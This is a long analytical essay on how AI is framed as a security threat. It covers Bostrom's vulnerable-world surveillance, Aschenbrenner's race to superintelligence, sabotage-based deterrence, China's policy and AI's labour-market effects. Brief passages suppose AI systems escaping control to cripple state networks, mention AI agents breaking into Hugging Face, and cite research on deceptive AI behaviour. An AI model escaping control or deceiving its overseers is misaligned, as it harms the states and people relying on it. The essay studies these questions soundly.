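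Bostrom hypothesizes that the urn of possible inventions contains a "black ball", a technology that makes devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people have varied motives, with at least a few willing to cause destruction. To survive some black balls, humanity would need policing that could stop individuals before they act. Bostrom sketches a version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI and human monitors watch for forbidden activity.

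Bostrom's argument is Hobson and Corry's prime example of where an uncritical embrace of security can lead. His defenders can answer that the argument is conditional. He does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, only to establish what would be necessary if it were, and he discusses the danger of tyranny at length. That answer clears him of proposing mass surveillance today, but it does not address how such reasoning works in politics. A government cannot know in advance whether a new technology will threaten civilization. Officials who fear one can therefore demand the powers now, on the ground that it would be too late once the technology exists, and the argument includes no condition for giving those powers back.

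Whether AI belongs in this category depends on who can build or run a dangerous system. Today the most capable models come from a few companies with enormous data centres. While that lasts, a regulator can watch those facilities and leave everyone else alone, and embedded evaluators would be enough to see a good deal of what matters. Watching the large facilities would no longer be enough if better methods let small groups do the same work with ordinary equipment, or if dangerous models could be copied freely. Because nobody knows how much computing power is enough to be fatal, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a treaty under which no one could operate more than the equivalent of eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without supervision. Each improvement in methods would be a reason to lower that limit, and a low enough limit would bring small businesses and private homes under supervision.

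Slowing frontier AI development could postpone that problem if it leaves fewer dangerous capabilities to copy. Another possibility is to spread defences as widely as the danger. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used AI to defend itself against the July attack, and he argued that defenders everywhere need open tools they can afford. This is resilience in Sears's sense, and it doesn't require anyone to watch the whole population, but it does require defences to keep up with threats. That may be realistic for software, where a company can patch a flaw in hours. An engineered pathogen spreads through people, who are much harder to protect than software, and open models that help a hospital protect its network might also help someone design such a pathogen.

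## The state and its allies as what is threatened

Governments are responsible for their own countries, not for all of humanity, so many officials and some AI researchers describe the danger of AI as a danger to the state. A rival country might build better AI and use it to dominate. Criminals or terrorists might use AI to attack. AI systems might also escape control and damage the state that built them, or its neighbours. These dangers call for different responses, because building AI faster than a rival does not stop terrorists and may make it more likely that AI systems will escape control.

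The strongest case for seeing AI as a threat to the state starts from the fact that a state can protect its people only if it can resist other states. Most inventions change the balance between states only a little, and a country that falls behind in stealth aircraft can make up for it with submarines or missiles. AI could be different if it becomes able to do research itself, because the leading country would then advance in every field at once, leaving a country that had fallen behind no field in which to compensate. A government that waited for proof of this might get it only after a rival had pulled away. Because nobody can be sure what the rival would do with such an advantage, a person can accept this argument without believing that AI will turn on humanity or that the rival is unusually wicked.

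Speakers often treat a threat to a state's power as a threat to its survival. Britain lost its industrial and naval lead in the twentieth century but continued to govern itself. A country whose AI companies came second might likewise become poorer and less influential without being conquered. The national case for emergency action therefore depends on showing that coming second in AI would be far worse than coming second in most other technologies.

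### A rival that gets ahead

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Their introduction to the commission's 2021 final report, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, said that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They described China as a peer of the United States in many areas of AI and a leader in some. They also saw a contest of values, because the Chinese government uses AI to watch and repress people at home and, increasingly, abroad. Their most concrete worry was that a blockade could cut America off from the hardware its AI runs on, because a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips.

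The letter is urgent, but most of its remedies belong to ordinary politics. Schmidt and Work wanted perhaps $35 billion for chip manufacturing, $40 billion for AI research, a technology council in the White House, a training academy for government programmers and easier immigration for skilled workers. They compared the spending with Eisenhower's interstate highways. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report Executive Summary* has a more sweeping plan to reorganize the government and "reorient the nation", but Congress could still debate and amend all of it. The commissioners presented AI as a threat to American security and prosperity, but they asked for money and attention rather than the suspension of any rules.

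Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presents the rivalry as a question of survival in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, who could make a century's worth of military advances in less than a decade. His example of the result is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons twenty to thirty years more advanced destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a similar mismatch, and that a few months might be enough if progress became very fast. He expects the advantage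 to hold even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles.

Aschenbrenner then argues that China could win the race to superintelligence. It can make serviceable AI chips, though at higher cost, and in a decade it added about as much electricity generating capacity as the United States has in total. He considers the security of American laboratories trivial to defeat, so China could also steal what it failed to invent. A dictator who got superintelligence first could make his rule permanent, because robot soldiers and police would never join a coup. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what China's leaders intend, but he is unwilling to let the survival of the "free world" depend on their restraint.

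Gideon Futerman, who criticizes the series using securitization theory, counted 31 uses of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". Word counts are a crude measure of what a writer cares about, and Aschenbrenner does discuss how new weapons could kill everyone. But his closing principles in *V. Parting Thoughts* have a similar balance: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". Only the last covers a danger that Americans and Chinese would share. He briefly dismisses an indefinite pause, partly because he thinks American leadership is the only realistic path to safe AI.

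Five months later, a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). This is the first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners voted to approve. The commissioners define AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every kind of thinking and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. They wanted Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that obliges suppliers to fill certain government orders first.

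According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commissioners saw the two countries as "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it was critical for the United States to move first, and that the commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. He mentioned the space race and the Apollo programme, which imply a different kind of politics from the Manhattan Project, because Congress debated Apollo's budget in public but most of its members learned the Manhattan Project's purpose only after Hiroshima.

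In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in AI. In its report that November, the commission linked AI with quantum computing and predicted that the leader in both would control the encryption of the digital economy (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). By 2026, some official warnings were more about depending on Chinese AI than about losing to China. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely use Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, and that much of this use is hard to track. The chairmen compared the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a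 congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions.

Warnings about dependence combine Corry's two types of framing. The chairmen name an adversary with a deliberate strategy, which is typical of a threat-based framing, but the harm builds gradually through thousands of sensible purchases. Their remedies include building an American alternative, finding out which models are running where, and sharing information about threats. Dependence could weaken a state for decades without creating the moment of decision that a securitizing move requires.

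### Criminals, terrorists and small states

Schmidt and Work also expected criminals and terrorists to use AI to carry out cyberattacks and turn commercial drones into weapons. A lead over China does not protect against such people, who may be using an older, stolen or free model. Deterrence is also less reliable against them, because a terrorist group may have no territory or economy to lose. The state has to prevent them from getting dangerous capabilities or make their attacks fail.

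Aschenbrenner applies the same reasoning to small hostile states. He cites US assessments that North Korea has a biological weapons programme but limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. If the programme lacks expertise, a stolen superintelligence could supply it. His example shows why the theft of a model's *weights*, the trained numbers that make it work, worries people who otherwise disagree about China. The argument has limits, though, because a weapons programme needs laboratories, materials and tests as well as advice.

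The British government gave this kind of danger priority in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test advanced models and study loss of control, so part of the change was only in name. The name still matters for the state framing because "security" suggests an attacker and gives police and intelligence agencies an obvious role, whereas "safety" can refer to harm to anyone, including a job applicant whom a biased system rejects.

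Misuse of AI by outsiders is the danger to the state on which rival governments' interests overlap most. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a small group can make a pathogen, and each would benefit if the other guarded its models well.

### AI systems that damage the state

An AI system that escaped control could cripple a state without killing its population. It might take over government computers, cut off power or interfere with weapons. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had entered a military network instead, officials would have faced a breach with no hostile government behind it and nobody to deter. Distance would offer little protection against such a system, so a country also has reason to care how carefully its rivals test theirs.

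A system can do this kind of harm without escaping. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies use a supposed arms race with China to get their models into defence and critical infrastructure without meeting established safety standards. The models are unreliable, and adversaries can exploit their flaws. They argue that measures officials justify as necessary for beating China may therefore put the United States at a disadvantage.

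Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later pioneered the analysis of technological risk. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he considered comparable to the ordinary risks of living. He thought experts should measure the risk and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. Starr did this work during an arms race, so the comparison is useful for challenging the idea that a country must choose between winning a race and keeping its standards. Khlaaf and Myers West do not show that lower standards have already harmed the United States more than faster adoption has helped it, and they doubt that the race is real. But their objection should worry even people who think it is real, because a commander gains nothing from receiving an unreliable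 system before the enemy does.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Schmidt returned to the subject with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They treat rival states, terrorists and loss of control as parts of one security problem. Hatz (2025) summarizes their plan in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI. The United States would strengthen its own AI industry, keep dangerous AI from rogue actors by securing chips and model weights, and rely on deterrence between the major powers.

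The deterrence argument adapts *mutual assured destruction*, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

1. Suppose one state seems close to building a superintelligence for itself alone. If it keeps control of the system, it can dominate its rivals. If it loses control, the system may endanger them anyway. The rivals have reason to stop the project in both cases.
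2. They have the means to stop it. Advanced AI depends on large data centres, power supplies and staff, all of which are vulnerable. A rival could tamper with a training run, launch a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the building.
3. Each government knows this about the others. A bid for dominance would probably fail before it paid off, so there is little reason to begin one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence, modelled on the nuclear kind, that they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Here, a state threatens to stop a rival from achieving AI dominance, so it has to act before the harm occurs and on incomplete evidence.

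That makes detection the most serious difficulty. Seismic sensors can pick up a nuclear test, but a superintelligence project may look from outside like any other commercial data centre, and a breakthrough may come from a better method rather than a larger data centre. A government could attack a rival that has done nothing unusual, or miss a real project and perhaps have no second chance to stop it. There is also no agreed line between improving a product and seeking dominance.

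Sabotage also does less damage than nuclear retaliation. Replacing a wrecked data centre takes money and time, but if the builders have copies of the weights elsewhere, they can start again in greater secrecy and with better defences. The saboteur would then have to strike again, each time risking war with a nuclear power. Hatz also reports a proposal by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers might coexist if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, because if the fear of retaliation keeps data centres safe, sabotage can no longer deter anyone from building a superintelligence inside them.

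A defender of the argument can reply that deterrence has never required certainty. A moderate chance of losing an enormous investment might discourage a government, and inspections or an agreed definition of a forbidden project would make mistakes less likely. But rivals who could agree on inspections would already have solved much of the problem. The argument works better as a warning against a Manhattan Project for AI, because an open attempt to win outright gives the other side its best reason to attack. Aschenbrenner, who wants to win, also expects tremendous incentives for a first strike.

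### What Beijing says is at stake

Chinese leaders also link AI to the fate of the nation, but they seldom describe a race to one decisive invention. In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a development plan that called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China a world centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan presents AI as a source of economic growth and military strength, but also as a possible danger to employment, privacy and social stability.

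Both concerns fit the "holistic" concept of national security that Xi Jinping introduced in 2014, which extends from territory to food, culture and data. It puts political security first, meaning above all the rule of the Communist Party. Chinese officials also insist on coordinating development and security, by which they mean that growth and technical independence make the country harder to coerce, while disorder or foreign control would put growth at risk. On this view, falling behind in AI and a chatbot that spreads forbidden political ideas are both security problems. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance and warned of unprecedented risks.

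In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He attributes the appeal's effectiveness to the need to keep the regime secure and to an old anxiety about technological backwardness, which Chinese histories connect with the country's defeats by better-armed foreign powers in the nineteenth century. His study suggests a different role for the audience from the one in Wæver's theory. A one-party government hardly needs a parliament's permission to break the usual rules, but it does need thousands of officials and firms to put money and effort into its priorities. The study predates the recent surge in large language models, so it explains how the framing developed better than it explains present policy.

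Beijing speaks of humanity when it addresses the rest of the world. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for human control of AI and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. Opposing such groups clearly serves China's own national interest. China is also beginning to treat its best models as assets to guard. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Research* listing for November 2026 includes a bulletin on proposed Chinese rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models.

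Public texts cannot establish what Chinese leaders believe in private, but they are evidence against the assumption that Beijing must be running the same race as Washington. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes an advantage that China could gain by using AI throughout its factories and collecting the data they produce. Cheap open models make this possible without the best chips. China could keep that advantage even if an American programme reached AGI first.

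### The free world as a referent object

Aschenbrenner writes about the survival of the free world, not only of the United States. In Buzan and Wæver's terms, this is an attempt at macrosecuritization, with an alliance of democracies as the referent object and the Cold War as the obvious precedent. He seems sincere, and says he values democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a system that can correct its mistakes, a reason people in any country could accept.

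Yet nearly everything he proposes is for Americans to do. The largest computing clusters must be in the United States, American laboratories must "put the national interest first", and the US government would use its lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else. A Japanese or French citizen belongs to the free world whose survival is at stake but would have no vote on how fast to go or when to stop. Schmidt and Work give allies a somewhat larger role, since they want democracies to develop privacy standards and norms for AI together.

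Describing AI as a threat to the allies as well as the United States changes policy only if the allies can restrain the United States. A real alliance programme might share the most capable models among its members, or let them jointly delay a system they considered unsafe. Without such powers, a policy to protect the free world is hard to distinguish from one to keep the United States ahead, and governments outside the alliance have little reason to try to distinguish them.

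### Whether a lead would last, and whether it would make anyone safer

The national case is strongest if a country can gain a decisive lead in AI and use it to make the technology safe. The Gulf War shows only that a gap of twenty or thirty years in weapons can decide a battle. For Aschenbrenner's conclusion to follow, a lead of a few years in AI has to become a gap of decades in usable weapons. Factories, tests and training take time, and he concedes that such frictions could slow the process. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Disarming a country that does have them would require near-perfect success, because even a few surviving missiles could destroy cities. A decisive advantage may still be possible, but nobody has shown that it would follow from being first.

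A lead also has to last. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models perform close to the frontier, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, each American advance also helps China. The gap in computing power is wider. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the review commission's 2026 report found that this gap was still significant, mainly because of US export restrictions, although Chinese companies had gained remote access to Nvidia chips through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The United States may therefore be well ahead in computing power but only narrowly ahead in what its models can do.

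Secrecy would help hold rivals back, but probably not enough. Hatz describes a study by Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that rivals would stay close behind even if AI laboratories were as well guarded as Los Alamos, which would leave very little time for safety research near the end of the race.

Aschenbrenner has a good point about the value of that time. He suggests that the leader might need an extra six months to make a system safe, which would use a quarter of a two-year lead but is three times as long as a two-month lead. Some scholarship supports him. According to Hatz's summary, Stafford and colleagues find that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that investment in safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

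A leading state must also be willing to give up some of its lead for safety, and the argument for gaining a lead makes this harder. Officials who believe that a few months could decide the nation's survival will not readily give up six months, especially if they can't be sure how far behind the rival is. The Manhattan Project continued after Allied intelligence had concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, adds that the proposed government takeover of the laboratories depends on AI remaining controllable, and that later research on deceptive behaviour in AI weakens the optimism about safety. Dubach also finds the series' forecasts less convincing on politics than on computing and energy, and the decision to give up a lead for safety is a political one.

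In Aschenbrenner's last step, once the United States is clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules against proliferation. He says America handled nuclear weapons this way, but the history that Hatz reviews suggests otherwise. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and Boudreaux and colleagues say this was because the Soviets believed it would cement American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, almost twenty years after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

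## Workers and livelihoods as what is threatened

Trade unions, some legislators and a few of the executives who sell AI warn that it could leave many people without work, even in a country that leads the world in the technology. For them, the referent object is workers. The danger they describe could arise without a system escaping control or a rival getting ahead. For example, a whole call centre could lose its jobs to a model that answers every customer's question correctly, as its makers intended.

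### Who speaks for workers

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, leads the Democratic side of the US Senate's health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) committee. In October 2025 his staff issued a minority report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), forecasting that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. They also raised an older grievance: by their figures, productivity has risen by 150 per cent and corporate profits by more than 370 per cent since 1973, while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week.

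*Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents workers as under threat. Its title describes a war against them, and in the text Sanders blames a "handful of oligarchs", including Elon Musk and Larry Ellison, who he says have rigged the economy for decades. Morning Star, a left-wing British newspaper, paraphrased him as saying that AI and robotics threaten to destroy the American working class. If that paraphrase is accurate, Sanders was claiming that the survival of a class is at stake.

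The estimate that AI could displace nearly 100 million US jobs is weak as a forecast of job losses, and is closer to a count of jobs that AI might affect. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* reports that Sanders's staff asked ChatGPT to predict how AI and automation would affect particular industries. Particle.news' *Senate Staff Report Warns AI Could Displace Nearly 100 Million U.S. Jobs* lists some of the results, including 89 per cent of fast-food and counter workers, 64 per cent of accountants and 47 per cent of truck drivers. A chatbot can give a usable rating of whether software could do a task, and economists use such ratings, but it is not a special source of information on how quickly employers will buy the software or how much new work cheaper services will create.

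Executives have made similar predictions. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an interviewer that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. He said that AI developers owed people honesty about what was coming. He knows more than most about what the models can do, but an AI company also gains customers when employers believe that its product can replace staff. That summer Jim Farley, the head of Ford, said that AI would replace half of America's white-collar workers.

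Union leaders in California have made a more modest claim. Lorena Gonzalez is president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, which represents 1,300 unions. In a statement released by state senator Jerry McNerney's office, she asked the governor to "protect the dignity of work" by requiring human oversight of decisions that affect a worker's pay or livelihood. She wanted a person to be accountable for each dismissal, a demand as much about rights as about jobs, and did not say that workers as a class might disappear.

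### Why losing a job seldom counts as a matter of survival

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde included a chapter on the economy in their 1998 book, but they were unsure it belonged there. Floyd (2019) reviews their reasons in *Evidence of securitization in the economic sector of security in Europe*. The main one is that "insecurity is a basic feature of life in a market economy". Competition works by letting firms fail, and their employees then lose their jobs. A speaker who says a company or trade must survive is asking an audience to treat something it regularly accepts as intolerable. Telephone switchboard operators, for example, lost their occupation without any government declaring an emergency.

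The three theorists allow an exception when a failure would bring down the whole system. The collapse of several large banks, unlike the failure of one, can threaten the economy. Floyd examines Cyprus in 2013, where the government severely restricted the movement of money as part of an international bailout. The loss of one occupation to AI would not meet this test. Unemployment might meet it if it were so high that households stopped spending and defaulted on their mortgages. The referent object would then be the economy, however, and a government could rescue the economy without restoring the lost jobs.

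Floyd finds this threshold puzzling. If something becomes a security issue whenever a speaker and an audience agree that it is one, theorists should not decide in advance which objects deserve to survive. Her logic is right, but the threshold still helps predict what audiences will accept. That prediction may fail for AI. People tolerate the loss of jobs partly because they expect to find others. Past experience supports this expectation, because human abilities are general enough that workers displaced by one machine could move to tasks it could not do. If AI could learn the next job as easily as the last one, the expectation would no longer be reasonable. The whole case for treating AI differently from the power loom depends on this possibility.

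Losing work can literally threaten survival. Floyd's summary of the 1998 chapter counts losing access to basic necessities (adequate food, water, clothing, shelter and education) as a threat to individuals. Whether unemployment does this depends on savings, family and the state. A Dane who is laid off might live less comfortably, while an uninsured American might lose the treatment that keeps her alive. Income support can therefore remove the threat to survival without saving any jobs, and someone who still objects to the job losses is defending something other than subsistence.

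A community can also be at stake. Suppose a city depends on call centres, and employers close them all within two years. Shops would lose customers, the council would lose revenue, and young people would leave. Even people who could find work elsewhere would lose the place they shared. The Copenhagen School would place this loss in the societal sector, where the referent object is a group's identity. It is unclear whether job losses from AI will be concentrated in this way. Brookings cites work by Manning and Aguirre (2026) on which places and groups are most exposed to AI and which are more likely to adapt if jobs are lost.

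Some people warn that mass unemployment would bring riots or revolution. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde noticed this pattern in general and concluded that much talk of economic security is really about survival in another sector. When economic hardship sets off an uprising, the threat is to the regime's survival. The argument now treats workers as a people to fear rather than people to protect. This difference matters once a government acts, because it can calm unrest with unemployment benefits or with riot police and closer surveillance, and both protect the state. A union that argues from unrest may win attention from ministers who would ignore an appeal to fairness, but it lets them choose the remedy.

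### What the employment figures show

The most detailed American evidence comes from payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used anonymized records from ADP, a payroll company. They followed the same employers from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. They ranked occupations by *exposure*, an estimate of how far language models could take over a job's tasks, and divided them into fifths.

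They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

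About half of the 19 per cent shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Employers have been hiring fewer young people, and dismissals are not the main cause of the shortfall. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. On the same measure, the shortfall has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025.

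Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined how people use AI, drawing on data about the tasks users bring to Claude. The declines are in occupations where users mostly have the model do the task for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work. One explanation is that models are good at what graduates learn from books but bad at what employees learn over years on the job, so they replace beginners and make experienced workers more productive.

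Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed the gap on interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and made it more expensive for companies to expand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and account for each occupation's sensitivity to rates.

Remote work is a harder rival explanation to rule out, because the jobs AI can do are usually done at a computer and so can often be done from home. A manager who rarely sees her staff may hesitate to hire a beginner, who would learn by sitting next to somebody, or may decide that work done outside the office can also be done abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap persists when they control for remote work. They add that remote work would not predict a decline among the young and in jobs where AI does the task outright.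 Their point about age is not very strong, since the difficulty of training people at a distance would also affect the young. Their point about the type of job is better, because working from home does not obviously explain why employment should fall where people hand tasks to AI and hold up where they use it as an assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for the education an occupation requires, which might mean that graduates are struggling for some other reason, or that AI is replacing what degrees teach. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says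 that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, which is early for an effect of ChatGPT, released on November 30 of that year.

Official figures show no general collapse in employment. The American unemployment rate fell to 4 per cent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though economists had expected them to add 90,000. But with older workers retiring and immigration falling, the economy may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that new claims for unemployment benefit had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years and that there were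 1.09 vacancies for every unemployed person. It also says that young Americans "have virtually been locked out of the labour market".

A low unemployment rate can hide people who have given up looking for work, and the labour force did shrink by about a million over the year. But IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000, to 5.5 million, which is evidence against widespread discouragement, at least in November.

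Nearly 164 million Americans had jobs in November, so for the Senate forecast to come true, about six in ten of those jobs would have to disappear by 2035. Eighteen months into Amodei's forecast, which runs to 2030, unemployment is well below 10 per cent, though hiring has slowed in entry-level jobs, where he said trouble would start. Neither he nor Sanders claimed that the losses had already happened, and models have improved quickly enough that the calm of 2026 is limited evidence about 2030. The data do not support the claim that workers as a class face an emergency now. So far the losses appear to fall on young people trying to enter particular occupations, while their older colleagues are doing well.

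### Protection at work

California has gone furthest in turning the concern into law. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package that "prohibits employers from relying solely on AI" when they discipline or dismiss people, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). The main bill, SB 947, which its supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, applies from July 2027. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, when an employer relies primarily on an automated system's output, a human must check it against the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The worker receives a written notice naming a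 contact, and can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

The bill followed an ordinary political course. Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025, and HR Dive reports that he objected to burdening any business that used "even the most innocuous tools". McNerney, the bill's author, returned with a narrower version, which passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10. Employers then got nine months to prepare.

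The vetoed bill covered hiring, promotion and dismissal, but the new law covers only discipline and dismissal. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right, young people are losing out because firms do not hire them, and a rule about firing cannot help with that. The broader bill would not have created vacancies either, but it would have applied to the software that sorts applications.

CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* includes potential job losses among the threats the laws address, but the laws do little to prevent those losses. Under SB 951, an employer can still replace staff with AI in a mass layoff, but must say so in the notice that state law already requires and list the jobs affected, the functions automated and the type of technology. The notices will give economists better data, although a firm that stops advertising for juniors will not have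 to file one. Another law, AB 1883, forbids employers to use AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, which protects privacy more than employment. A rule that lawyers may not hand core tasks such as drafting briefs to AI comes closest to reserving work for people.

Whether any of this amounts to securitization depends on how strict a test a scholar uses. It does not under the original theory, because nobody suspended a rule. Floyd describes more permissive tests. Mark Salter looks for new executive powers, and California's governor gained almost none. Sarah Léonard counts any measure that is new to an issue in its political setting, so a first-in-the-nation law could qualify. Floyd herself asks whether somebody acted and justified the act by referring to an earlier claim about a threat. Newsom's statement that AI should not "come at the expense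 of workers and families" could support a case under her test, although he was talking about fairness, not survival. But counting a rule about notices and second opinions as a security measure would leave the term of little use for distinguishing emergencies from legislation.

### Sharing the gains, or stopping the machines

Other proposals leave employers free to automate but try to share out the proceeds. Sanders's staff recommended a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a federal minimum wage of $17 an hour, stronger overtime rules and equity stakes for workers. Although the report's title describes a war, these are ordinary social democratic policies that Congress could debate without mentioning AI, and Sanders had campaigned for several of them long before ChatGPT. They are easier to defend than the forecast of 100 million lost jobs, because they would still make sense if that forecast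 were badly wrong.

Taxes on automation can either slow the replacement of workers or support them afterwards. The Senate report also proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers, which would slow replacement by making it more expensive. Amodei has suggested that AI companies contribute a small share of their revenue, perhaps 3 per cent, whenever someone pays to use a model. His tax would fund income support without slowing replacement. Someone who thinks wages are in danger could accept either tax, but someone who values the work itself has reason to prefer the robot tax.

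Collective bargaining gives workers a say before the change happens. The dockworkers' union on the American east and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and its contract the following year kept limits on automated port machinery and tied some new equipment to new hiring. The machines were cranes, not AI systems, but office workers could use the same method. Bargaining works best for workers whose strikes cause serious disruption, such as dockworkers, who can close a port, but a graduate looking for a first job has no employer to bargain with and no coworkers to strike with.

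In December 2025 Sanders called for a moratorium on building new data centres, so that democracy could catch up with the technology. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to stop construction until Congress had passed safeguards for workers and the public. The bill resembles the ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute wants, in that it would take the unusual step of stopping a lawful industry across a whole country. The procedure is ordinary, though, since Congress would vote on the bill and could repeal it, and towns often pause building while they rewrite their planning rules. The bill would also restrict the construction of data centres rather than their use, so existing ones could go on replacing call-centre staff while a hospital that needed more computing power would have to wait.

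A moratorium would also divide the workers it is meant to defend. The Los Angeles Times credits the boom in AI investment with boosting blue-collar hiring, and in November factories added 13,000 jobs and construction firms 8,000. A halt might help a graduate whose job applications go unanswered, but it would put an electrician wiring a data centre in Ohio out of work.

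## Rights, democracy and social order as what is threatened

AI could damage the way people live together even if humanity survives, the state stays independent and most workers keep their jobs. In an early example, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk to help choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and drove many into debt by demanding the money back. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

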